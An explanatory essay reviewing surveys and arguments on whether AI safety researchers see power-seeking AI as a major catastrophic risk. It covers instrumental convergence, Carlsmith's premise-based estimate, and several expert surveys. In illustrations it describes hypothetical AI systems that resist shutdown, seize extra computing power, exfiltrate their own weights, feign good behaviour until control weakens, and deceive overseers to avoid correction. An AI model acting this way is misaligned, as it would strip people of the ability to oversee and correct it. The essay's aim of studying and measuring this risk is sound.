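# Do AI safety researchers regard power-seeking AI as a major catastrophic risk? The evidence from surveys and interviews

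## What does it mean to call power-seeking AI a major catastrophic risk?

A power-seeking AI is one that gains or keeps resources, influence or freedom from correction, in ways its designers did not intend, because these help it reach its goals. The fear is that a capable enough system would take control of humanity's future, an outcome known as AI takeover. AI safety researchers, who work to prevent harm from advanced AI, have argued about this possibility for years. Their opinions now matter to legislators too. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point out in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* that California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both give developers duties concerning "loss of control" over AI.

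To interpret surveys and interviews about what these researchers believe, a reader needs to know which danger the question described, how bad an outcome had to be to count, what kind of number respondents gave, and who the respondents were.

### Why an AI system might seek power

A misaligned AI is a system whose goals or behaviour differ from what its developers or users intend, and most misaligned behaviour does not involve seeking power. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, imagines a system that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a fault in its objectives, supplies only one of them during certain storms. People in the other town may suffer badly, but the system does not threaten humanity's future. It would become power-seeking if it hacked into extra computers to plan its deliveries better, or resisted engineers trying to remove it from the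 grid.

The main reason to expect such behaviour is the instrumental convergence hypothesis, which holds that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so agents with very different final goals may pursue the same means. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. Money, information and computing power also help with most goals, as does preventing anyone from changing the goal.

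An experiment that Carlsmith describes gives a small hint of this. OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated room. It rewarded the agents only for hiding or finding, yet both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps in the room. Carlsmith adds that OpenAI was not trying to discourage this, and that it is unclear how much planning the agents were doing.

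An agent may not pursue power even if power would be useful to it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An argument for catastrophe must also show that AI systems would pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. Thorstad finds no good argument for that claim. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the narrower claim that AI systems will catastrophically resist being switched off, which it says requires substantial extra assumptions.

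Thorstad thinks the best-known mathematical argument has the same problem. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a theorem in 2021 about agents that move between states and collect rewards, where shutdown is a state the agent can't leave. If any set of rewards is shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many shufflings favour keeping options open as favour shutting down. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. By the same theorem, most shufflings now favour entering the network. So either the danger has an easy fix, or we can learn little about what a real agent will do by counting its options.

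Carlsmith partly answered the bank robbery example before Thorstad posed it. Most people never try to found a billion-dollar company, because it is rarely worth the effort, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Much of people's restraint may come from how hard power is to get, and a very capable system might get it easily. Tarsney's mathematical results give this some support. He considers agents with randomly drawn goals and finds that power is generally useful to them, but that many of their options cannot be ranked by power without knowing the agent's final goals. The prediction that agents will seek power is firmer for those with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which is the case people worry about. Still, developers don't draw goals at random, and Tarsney is unsure how much weight the wider argument deserves.

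That wider argument has several steps. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, gives four: some AI systems become capable enough to pose the danger, some of those develop misaligned goals, some of the misaligned ones seek power, and their power-seeking permanently disempowers humanity, which is an existential catastrophe. Anyone who wants a single number can give each step a conditional probability, meaning its probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened, and multiply:

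P(catastrophe) = P(capable) × P(misaligned | capable) × P(seeks power | both) × P(disempowers humanity | all three)

A researcher who gives each of four steps a probability of 80% ends up with an overall probability of 41%, while one who gives each step 50% ends up at about 6%. Moderate disagreement about each step can therefore produce a roughly sevenfold difference in the final estimate. Carlsmith used a six-step version to estimate the risk by 2070, which he put at about 5% in 2021 and above 10% a year later.

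### Dangers that are easy to confuse with it

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts the dangers of advanced AI partly by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, it is the user, such as a hacker who gets an AI system to help attack a power network. In misalignment, it is the AI system, which knowingly (in a loose sense) causes harm its developer did not intend. In a mistake, nobody has bad intent, as when a system overloads a transmission line because it had no information that the line needed repair. Structural risks arise from interactions between many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault.

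Power-seeking AI is one kind of misaligned AI. A system that confidently gives answers that contradict what it has learned is also misaligned, but it may not seek power.

AI-enabled human takeover is a different danger, in which a person or small group uses AI that obeys them to seize lasting power. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that success in aligning AI with people's intentions may make misuse easier, so a researcher could reasonably become more worried about coups as they become more optimistic about alignment. War is also a separate danger, because two states could fight a ruinous war over AI, or with it, even if every AI system on both sides followed its orders.

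Shah and colleagues say that their four areas overlap. Their example is a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Respondents could not easily classify this case on a questionnaire with one box for misuse and another for misalignment.

"Loss of control", the phrase used in the new laws, covers more than power-seeking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it for scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It distinguishes active loss of control, in which a system undermines human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions that they are no longer in control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both, and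 adds that humans might deliberately release highly autonomous systems. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can also lose control through disruption alone, even if no AI system gains it. If a researcher puts the probability of loss of control at 20%, we therefore can't tell how much of that is risk from power-seeking AI.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Carlsmith and Hadshar use "existential catastrophe" to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction clearly qualifies, but whether permanent disempowerment does depends on what sort of future would follow it. Disempowerment is also harder to picture, since billions of people could live on, perhaps in comfort, with no say over what happens next. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that an irreversible loss of control need not end in extinction, and describes outcomes ranging from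 dystopias to the complete marginalisation of humanity.

Carlsmith treats the move from disempowerment to existential catastrophe as a separate step, because some people expect that AI systems in charge would build a good future. Someone who believes this could consistently assign a high probability to AI takeover and a low one to existential catastrophe.

Other definitions use a threshold. A question about global catastrophic risk might specify the death of a tenth of the world's population, or a sum of money. Carlsmith uses a threshold of $1 trillion of damage, but only to define "high-impact" power-seeking, which falls well short of humanity losing control of its future. Stix and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, rate twelve scenarios from the literature on severity and persistence (how hard the harm is to stop). Their mildest class, "deviation", falls below the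 economic damage that the US government treats as a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can contain, perhaps with great difficulty. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as extinction. They exclude gradual human disempowerment because they consider it too uncertain.

An event can meet one of these definitions without meeting the other. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would meet the death threshold, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if humanity fully recovered. An AI takeover that killed no one but permanently ruined humanity's prospects would be an existential catastrophe that fell below the death threshold. Converting an answer about one into an answer about the other therefore requires assumptions that respondents may not share.

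### Four ways to measure concern

Even after a study has chosen a danger and a definition, saying that a researcher "regards it as a major risk" can mean at least four things: that the researcher thinks power-seeking AI has a high absolute probability of causing a catastrophe, thinks it accounts for a large share of the total probability of AI catastrophe, ranks it high on a list of dangers, or thinks it deserves more money and people than it gets.

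Take two invented researchers, Ada and Ben, and ask them about existential catastrophe this century.

| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled human takeover | 12% | 0.1% |
| War over or with AI | 9% | 0.1% |
| Power-seeking AI | 6% | 1.5% |
| Other human misuse | 3% | 0.3% |
| Total | 30% | 2% |
| Power-seeking AI's share of the total | 20% | 75% |
| Power-seeking AI's rank | third of four | first |
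| Should it get more resources? | no | yes |

Ada thinks a catastrophe from power-seeking AI is four times as likely as Ben does, but a study that asked them for the biggest danger would count Ben as worried and Ada as unworried. Their answers about resources also depend on other beliefs. Ada may think that companies already have commercial reasons to build obedient systems, and that spare money should go to preventing coups. Ben may think a 1.5% chance is enough to justify spending because the loss would be permanent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experts who, like Ben, consider loss of control likely enough to merit attention because it could be so severe.

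Rank also depends on how finely the list divides the risks. If the questionnaire split AI-enabled human takeover into three entries, for politicians, generals and company bosses, and Ada gave each 4%, power-seeking AI would rise to second place without any change in what she believes. This matters in practice because researchers have no standard list. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) collects many different schemes. One divides the risks into misalignment, single points of failure and overreliance, and another into malicious use, AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. Shares have a related weakness because categories often overlap, and then the shares don't add up to 100%.

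### Median, mean and spread

People who run surveys seldom publish every answer. They publish summaries, and for probabilities of catastrophe the choice of summary matters a great deal, because a few respondents usually give very high numbers. Imagine that ten researchers give these answers:

1%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50%, 90%

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, or the halfway point between the middle two if there is an even number of them. Here it is 5%. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of answers. Here it is 18.6%, which is higher than seven of the ten answers. Without the 90% answer, the mean would fall to 10.7% and the median would still be 5%.

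The median is the better guide to what a typical respondent thinks. But a legislator who believed each of the ten respondents was equally likely to be right would have reason to use the mean, because it reflects how high the alarmed minority's estimates are.

Neither shows how widely the answers vary. They range from 1% to 90%, with the middle half between 2% and 20%. Only two people answered 5%, so the median of 5% doesn't indicate agreement on that figure.

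### Who counts as an AI safety researcher

There is no licence or professional register for AI safety researchers. Technical researchers test AI systems and work on making them do what people intend, while governance researchers study laws, standards and institutions. Some work at frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, and others work at universities or independently. Thorstad's list of organisations that work on existential risk from AI also includes nonprofits, government institutes and grantmakers.

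Subject matter doesn't settle who counts as a safety researcher either. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares research on AI safety with research on AI ethics, and its safety categories include adversarial attacks, in which outsiders make a system do things its designers never intended. By that standard, someone who works on protecting image-recognition software from doctored photographs does safety research, but may never have thought much about AI takeover.

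Suppose the five highest of the ten answers above came from people at organisations that exist to reduce existential risk, and the five lowest from academics who make ordinary software robust. The median would be 20% in a survey of the first group alone and 2% in a survey of the academics, yet both surveys could describe their respondents as "AI safety researchers".

Surveying AI safety researchers is also somewhat circular. People often enter the field because they already believe the danger is serious, and someone who decides that it isn't may move to another subject and drop off the list from which a survey draws its invitations. Hadshar's review drew on the narrowest group. She interviewed six researchers, all of whom worked on existential risk from AI, and no sceptics. She acknowledges this, explaining that she lacked the resources for a representative sample and wanted people who knew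 the evidence. That is a sensible way to collect arguments, but six people chosen this way can't show what proportion of AI safety researchers is worried.

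## How likely do AI safety researchers think an AI catastrophe is?

People in the AI safety field have estimated the overall probability of an AI catastrophe in at least four surveys since 2021. The median estimates range from 10% to 80%. The most recent, from February 2026, is 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. No two surveys used the same question with the same kind of group, which explains at least some of the range.

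### Two surveys from 2021

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. They included researchers at MIRI and people who worked at OpenAI or had recently left it. The rest were at DeepMind, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports that 44 people answered, or about 38%.

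For both questions, respondents estimated how likely it was that the future would turn out "drastically less" valuable than it might have been. The cause in the first question was humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research, and in the second it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended. Neither question had a time limit.

For the first question, Bensinger asked respondents to compare our future with that of a similar world that had put enormous effort into technical safety research. His example was 10,000 excellent researchers working for the equivalent of 200 years, well before anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Respondents were therefore estimating how much danger such an effort would remove.

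The median answer was 20% for the first question and 30% for the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%. Several respondents gave a higher number for the second because good research doesn't help if the people building AI ignore it. One answered 20% and 90%, explaining that technical research was necessary but that a much broader set of efforts had to succeed too. Another answered 10% and 5%, reasoning that such a vast research effort might also find ways to prevent coordination failures between people.

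Individual answers varied widely. One respondent gave about 2% to both questions, and another gave 98% and 96%. The respondent who gave about 2% still put the chance that humans will achieve AGI at about 94%.

Some of the disagreement was between people at different employers. On the second question, the median was 70% among MIRI respondents and 26% among OpenAI respondents. But only five people said they worked at MIRI, and they don't explain the high overall result, since the median among respondents who named some other employer was still 26%. Seventeen of the 44 respondents named no employer, and nobody named DeepMind.

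Technical researchers may also have been more worried than those who worked on governance or strategy. Among the 19 technical and strategy researchers who said they worked at one of the research organisations, Bensinger found that 10 of the 15 technical researchers had answered above 10% on the first question, compared with one of the four strategy researchers. Four people are too few to establish much, especially as two strategy researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute gave answers very close to the 10% cut-off. Overall, 58% of the 19 answered above 10%, whereas Bensinger had expected at least 80% of safety researchers at these organisations to do so on a similar claim.

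*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) covered a similar population at around the same time, and 75 of the 135 researchers contacted responded. It focused on which scenarios they found most likely, but also asked for the total probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, the median estimate was about 10% overall (mean 23%), about 5% for the next 50 years (mean 12%), and about 25% if the communities most concerned about AI risk did no further work on it (mean 32%).

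This total was oddly low. Clarke and his colleagues counted misuse of AI as well as misalignment, and even cases where humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. If the same people had answered both surveys consistently, the total would have been at least as high as the answer to Bensinger's second question, but its median was a third as high.

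Bensinger suspected that the answer format affected the results. His respondents wrote down a number, whereas Clarke and his colleagues offered a list of options, with fourteen below 10% and only two above 90%, which respondents could easily take as a hint that low answers were normal. Bensinger acknowledged that his own survey may have been biased towards high answers, because he was known to consider the risk high. The surveys also reached different groups of people. MIRI staff made up 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey, but only 1 of 43 in the other, which left out OpenAI and DeepMind and included more small organisations. Nobody has worked out how much each of these differences affected the results.

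### The surveys of 2023 and 2026

The highest figures come from Conjecture, a London AI company that works on safety. *Conjecture internal survey* (Conjecture, 2023) reports the answers of 23 employees from across the company's teams. They gave a median chance of 70%, and a mean of 59%, that humans' inability to control advanced AI will cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. When the question also covered other causes, such as people using AI to do harm, the median was 80% and the mean 71%. Nobody answered below 10% on either question.

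Two dozen people who chose to work for the same small company are a poor guide to the field as a whole. But very high estimates were the norm among them, which shows that the very high estimates in other surveys don't come from just one or two eccentrics.

The 2026 figures come from a more senior group, the attendees of the Summit on Existential Security. The summit is a small event for leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, though critics have questioned how broad a range of opinion the guest list covers. Before the 2026 event, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine agreed to make their answers public.

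The respondents' median estimate was 25% and their mean was 34.1%. The middle half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. The most common answers were in the twenties, but nine respondents (15% of the total) answered 70% or higher.

Differences in when people expect powerful AI explain little of their disagreement about the risk. The organisers also asked when there would be a 50% chance of AGI, which they defined as AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. People who gave earlier dates tended to give higher probabilities of catastrophe, but the correlation was only −0.25, so the dates account for about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates.

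Several respondents commented on the word "disempowerment". One said that a future in which humans as they exist today had disappeared wouldn't count, as long as humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on events. Another wanted to exclude cases where humanity deliberately hands control to a successor species that shares many of its values. A third put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment considerably more likely, but said such a future might not be bad. One person wondered how much control most people have over their time even now.

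These readings could lead two attendees to give different numbers even if they expected the same future. If both expected AI systems to run the world in a way that people broadly endorse, one might count that outcome and the other leave it out. We also can't treat all of the 25% as a probability of catastrophe, since at least one respondent was counting outcomes that might turn out well.

The question also didn't mention AI, so answers could correctly include other risks, such as engineered pandemics or nuclear war. Given the event, most attendees probably had AI in mind, but one respondent said that most of their probability came from the wider effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war following a collapse of civilisation.

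### Two surveys that measured agreement instead

Other researchers have surveyed the field without asking for a probability of catastrophe. AE Studio, a company that does its own alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in 2024. It recruited nearly all of them through posts on two online forums. According to AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, respondents generally did not think current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI arrives, and more than 60% agreed with pausing or dramatically slowing AI development.

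These answers suggest serious concern in a larger sample than any of the four above. But they can't be turned into a probability of catastrophe, since a researcher who puts the danger at 5% may support a pause as firmly as one who puts it at 60%. The respondents were not especially gloomy, and were more hopeful about making significant progress on alignment before AGI than they expected their colleagues to be. AE Studio had a stake in the first result, since it pursues unusual approaches to alignment and cites the field's lack of confidence as a reason to fund more of them.

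*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field 2025) reports how far 111 AI experts agreed with various statements. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, but Field doesn't report what probability the respondents would give. Only about 9% of them were safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the study. The nine averages Field reports for this group all match a whole number of sevenths, rounded to two decimal places, so they are probably based on only seven people.

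On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), those safety researchers averaged 1.57 for the claim that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. They averaged 3.71 for a claim closer to the worry about power-seeking, that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI. Their agreement with the second claim was a good deal weaker than their disagreement with the first, which may mean that some people who take AI catastrophe seriously doubt this particular route to it. But with only seven researchers, one person switching from 5 to 1 would lower the average by 0.57.

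### Why the figures are not a trend

The surveys that did ask for probabilities are easier to compare side by side.

| Survey | Answers | What the probability was for | Time limit | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 | Drastic loss of the future's value from too little technical safety research | None | 20% | about 30% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 | Drastic loss of the future's value because AI doesn't do what its deployers intended | None | 30% | about 40% |
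| Clarke and colleagues, 2021 | 75 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, including misuse | None | 10% | 23% |
| Clarke and colleagues, 2021 | 75 | The same | 50 years | 5% | 12% |
| Conjecture, 2023 | 22 | Extinction or similar disempowerment because humans can't control AI | None | 70% | 59% |
| Conjecture, 2023 | 22 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI in general | None | 80% | 71% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, with no cause specified | 2100 | 25% | 34% |

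We can't tell from this table whether safety researchers have become more or less worried as AI has improved, because the answer depends on which earlier result we start from. Concern fell slightly by 2026, from 30% to 25%, if we start from Bensinger's second question, but more than doubled if we start from the total that Clarke and his colleagues obtained. Those two earlier results date from the same year, and the gap between them is larger than the apparent fall.

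The questions also covered different outcomes. Bensinger asked about lost value, and the future could lose most of its potential value even if humans stayed in charge. It also isn't clear how large a loss qualified. In a later discussion, Bensinger said he would count losing 10% of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, whereas the philosopher Toby Ord reserves the term for cases in which very little of that potential remains. The Summit question used a different threshold, and respondents' comments show that they didn't all interpret it the same way.

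Estimates also depend on the deadline in the question. In the survey by Clarke and his colleagues, a 50-year limit halved the median. The Summit's limit of 2100 may have made less difference, since the median attendee expected a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, which leaves more than 60 years for a catastrophe to happen. But nobody asked attendees the question without a deadline, so the size of the effect is unknown.

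Measuring a trend would require asking similar groups the same question several years apart. Bensinger described his survey as a one-off. A future Summit could repeat the 2026 question, but a different set of guests could give different answers even if no one's opinion had changed.

In every survey, the typical respondent considers the danger large. The lowest median estimate without a deadline is 10%, from a survey whose list of options may have encouraged low answers. People who accept a one-in-ten chance of an existential catastrophe regard it as a major risk by any ordinary standard. But respondents are far from consensus. Two Summit attendees may both work full time on preventing the same disaster even though one puts its probability at 5% and the other at 95%.

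### How much of the total is power-seeking AI?

The totals from 2021 and 2026 don't isolate the danger from power-seeking AI. The Summit figure might include wars, or coups by people with obedient AI systems, as well as AI takeover. But each total is an upper limit on the risk from any one cause. Half of the Summit respondents gave 25% or less to extinction and disempowerment from all causes combined, so at least half must, if they are consistent, give 25% or less to power-seeking AI causing either one by 2100. By the same reasoning, at least a quarter must give it 14% or less. The totals don't set a lower limit, because an attendee who answered 25% might think power-seeking AI accounts for nearly all of that risk or almost none. The organisers' separate question about resources is a better clue to how attendees rank the dangers.

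Bensinger's second question comes closer, because it leaves out coups in which an AI system does exactly what its owner wants. But it covers every kind of misaligned AI, whether or not the system seeks power. One respondent who answered 50% was including cases where AI changes people's preferences to something arbitrary and then satisfies them. Another who answered 50% noticed that the wording could even cover a future in which nobody ever builds AI good enough to achieve what people want. This respondent's answer was about 15% on the narrow reading they considered most plausible.

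Conjecture asked about loss of control separately from the total risk from AI, so its survey allows the most direct comparison of the two. The difference between the means suggests that employees put the additional risk from misuse and other causes at around 12 percentage points, although a couple of people skipped one of the questions. (The medians can't be subtracted, because the middle answers to the two questions may come from different people.) Most of the risk they saw therefore came from humans being unable to control AI, but this could include passive loss of control, which doesn't require any AI system to seek power.

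## Is power-seeking AI the danger they consider most likely?

Safety researchers don't consider any one way AI could cause a catastrophe clearly the most likely. The best evidence is the survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, which asked researchers to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say how it probably happened. The researchers assigned about a third of the probability to power-seeking AI systems on a strict definition of power-seeking, roughly the same as to war and deliberate misuse combined. On a looser definition, they assigned power-seeking systems about half.

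### The survey of scenarios

Clarke and his colleagues surveyed prominent safety and governance researchers in August 2020 and published a summary in 2021. Of the 135 people they invited, 75 (56%) answered. Some invitees worked independently and others at organisations such as MIRI, Open Philanthropy and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

Respondents gave a probability to each of five scenarios and to a sixth option, "other scenarios". Because the question was conditional, the answers show how respondents divided the danger among the scenarios, not how large they thought the danger was.

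| Scenario | Description in the survey, paraphrased | Power-seeking AI? |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world, and the future contains very little of what we value | Yes |
| Influence-seeking AI | Developers accidentally train several AI systems to seek influence. Once capable enough, the systems fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future | Yes |
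| Easy-to-measure goals | AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future | Borderline |
| War | Humans fight a war that causes an existential catastrophe, which would not have happened without advances in AI | No |
| Misuse | One or more people or groups cause the catastrophe by intentionally misusing AI, outside a war of that kind | No |
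| Other | Anything else | Unclear |

"Superintelligence" is named after a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The influence-seeking scenario comes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. As Astral Codex Ten explains it, an AI system with its own goals would have a reason to behave well while people could replace it, since good behaviour would keep it running and in charge of important resources. If a crisis then weakened human control, many such systems might start pursuing their real goals at once.

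The scenario about easy-to-measure goals, also from Christiano, is harder to classify. Astral Codex Ten describes a robot police officer, told to reduce the crime rate, that makes crimes as difficult as possible to report and then deceives everyone involved so that they don't close the loophole. Distorting the statistics is misaligned behaviour but needn't involve seeking power, whereas the deception does, because it protects the robot from correction. A respondent who put 20% on this scenario could have been picturing either behaviour, or both.

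### No scenario came out ahead

The median answer for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the means were between 15% and 18%. "Other scenarios" had a higher median (20%) and a higher mean (25%) than any of them. The published summary gives only these ranges for the five, so we can't tell which was rated most likely, but the differences between them must have been small.

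Clarke and his colleagues also added up each person's answers for the three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control, including the borderline one. The median total was 50%, although the medians for the separate scenarios add up to at most 37.5%. This can happen when researchers favor different scenarios. If three researchers each put 80% on a different scenario and 10% on each of the other two, the median for every scenario is 10%, but all three are certain that misaligned AI would be the cause.

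There is no published total for the two scenarios that clearly involve power-seeking. We can estimate it from the means, which can be added in a way that medians can't:

- "Superintelligence" and influence-seeking AI together have a mean of between 30% and 36%.
- With easy-to-measure goals included, the mean is between 45% and 54%.
- War and misuse together also have a mean of between 30% and 36%.

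Whether power-seeking AI ranks well ahead of deliberate human action depends largely on how we count the borderline scenario. Some of the "other scenarios" may also have involved power-seeking, which could change the comparison. A few respondents described what they had in mind, but most of those ideas had never been written up publicly.

Although the averages were similar, most respondents thought some scenarios were much more likely than others. An even split would have put about 17% on each of the six options, but nearly two thirds of respondents (64%) gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. Every scenario also had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. For "Superintelligence", the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%, and answers were on average 13 percentage points from the mean. That distance would have been about 28 points if the respondents had formed six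 equal camps, each certain of a different scenario. Opinion was therefore about halfway between complete agreement and complete polarisation.

Respondents also had little confidence in their own answers. On a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain, I selected my answers randomly") to 6 (as certain as they would be about the odds on a fair die), the median rating was 2.

Respondents tended to worry more about the scenarios closest to their own work. According to Astral Codex Ten, which drew on the unpublished full results, those in government and policy were more concerned about war and misuse, while those in technical work were more concerned about alignment failures. The difference was about 15% versus 10% for a given scenario. Human misuse could therefore have ranked above power-seeking AI in a survey with more policy researchers.

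The survey used a flawed definition of a catastrophe "due to AI", which covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. One reader pointed out that this seems to include a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-aligned AI system would have prevented if someone had built it in time. The survey team replied that they had meant to include such cases, but should have made this clear and didn't know how respondents had understood the definition. Anyone who took it literally had a reason to assign more probability to "other scenarios" and less to power-seeking AI.

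Opinions may also have changed since 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT. They had already changed by then, as 69% of the survey's respondents had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. Clarke and his colleagues suggest that these people may have come to expect some other disaster to happen first, without finding the scenario itself any less plausible.

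### One estimate for power-seeking AI alone

In 2021, when he worked at Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith directly estimated the probability of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI, which shares don't measure. He considered AI systems that can outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand the world well enough to see how power would affect those plans. Each probability in the table assumes that everything in the rows above it has happened.

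| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build these systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
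| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Two premises lower the total most. One is that safe systems will be hard to build, which Carlsmith gave only a 40% chance. He expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release, and thought that regulation, liability and public anger would discourage companies from using systems they didn't trust. But a system might pretend to be safer than it is, and competition might push careless developers to take the risk anyway.

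He also gave a 40% chance that a trillion dollars of damage would escalate to the disempowerment of humanity. A disaster on that scale, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, could lead to product recalls, new laws or even worldwide bans, but it would also mean that people had not been responding well up to then.

The probability of a catastrophe also depends heavily on how the term is defined. On the same assumptions, the table puts power-seeking AI as nearly three times as likely to do a trillion dollars of damage as to cause an existential catastrophe.

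Carlsmith warned readers not to rely on the exact figure. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He added that he mostly discussed the subject with friends and colleagues, who were heavily selected for being worried about it.

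When he raised the estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, he didn't publish new figures for the six premises. Raising the premise that the systems will exist from 65% to 100% would bring the product to only about 8%, so he had probably become more pessimistic about some of the other premises as well.

### What his reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy asked people to review the report and give their own probabilities. Its questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, asked only for "rough subjective probabilities" on loosely defined claims. Twelve reviewers let Carlsmith publish their answers.

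The reviewers' overall estimates run from 0.00002%, or about one in five million, to more than 77%. Half of them gave 2% or less, and the median is about 3%. The lowest estimate came from Thorstad, who gave a 0.1% chance that safe systems will be much harder to build. The highest came from Nate Soares of MIRI, who gave 95% to a similar claim.

Reviewers with similar totals sometimes had very different worries:

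- The philosopher David Wallace's total was 2%, mainly because he put only a 10% chance on anyone being able to build such systems by 2070. His answers to the later questions imply a risk of about 17% if they can.
- An anonymous software engineer also arrived at 2%, but gave a 90% chance that the systems would be feasible. This reviewer expected early accidents to prompt a good response, and so put the chance of trillion-dollar damage at only 10%.
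- Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on AI safety at OpenAI, arrived at 0.5%. His answers imply about a 1% chance of permanent disempowerment, but he thought this had only an even chance of being a catastrophe, since the AI systems' values might be only slightly different from ours, or even better.

Wallace would have reason to become much more worried if the technology arrived early, while the engineer already expected it to arrive. A legislator who saw only the totals might miss this difference and conclude that the two agreed.

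Only one reviewer, the AI forecaster Eli Lifland, published figures that also allow a comparison with other dangers. He put the risk from power-seeking AI at 30% and the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35% to 40%, so power-seeking would account for 75% to 86% of the total. That is a much larger share than the typical respondent gave it in the scenario survey, but it is one person's opinion.

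The reviewers included several philosophers and an academic computer scientist, and Open Philanthropy wanted them for their criticisms. Because they weren't a sample of AI safety researchers, we can't infer what the field believes from their median answer. Their answers do show that people can read the same long argument carefully and still disagree by a factor of more than a million.

### How multiplying premises can mislead

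One problem with Carlsmith's method is that multiplying the probabilities of its six premises can give a different figure from a reviewer's own estimate of the overall risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, a reviewer who also forecasts AI progress, gave the premises probabilities of 77%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 95% and 98%. These multiply to about 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%.

Carlsmith discusses several reasons why the product might be too low. One is that people may find it hard to imagine that all the earlier premises are true. Reviewers estimating the probability of the fifth premise are supposed to picture a world that has built and deployed dangerous systems and already suffered a trillion dollars of damage. That world is probably worse than ours at handling AI, so disempowerment should seem more likely there. A reviewer who pictures today's institutions instead will give too low a number.

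People may also hesitate to give any premise a probability close to 100%, and this matters more as the number of premises grows. If each premise gets 90%, six premises give a combined probability of 53%, and ten give 35%. An author could make almost any conclusion look improbable by dividing the argument into enough steps.

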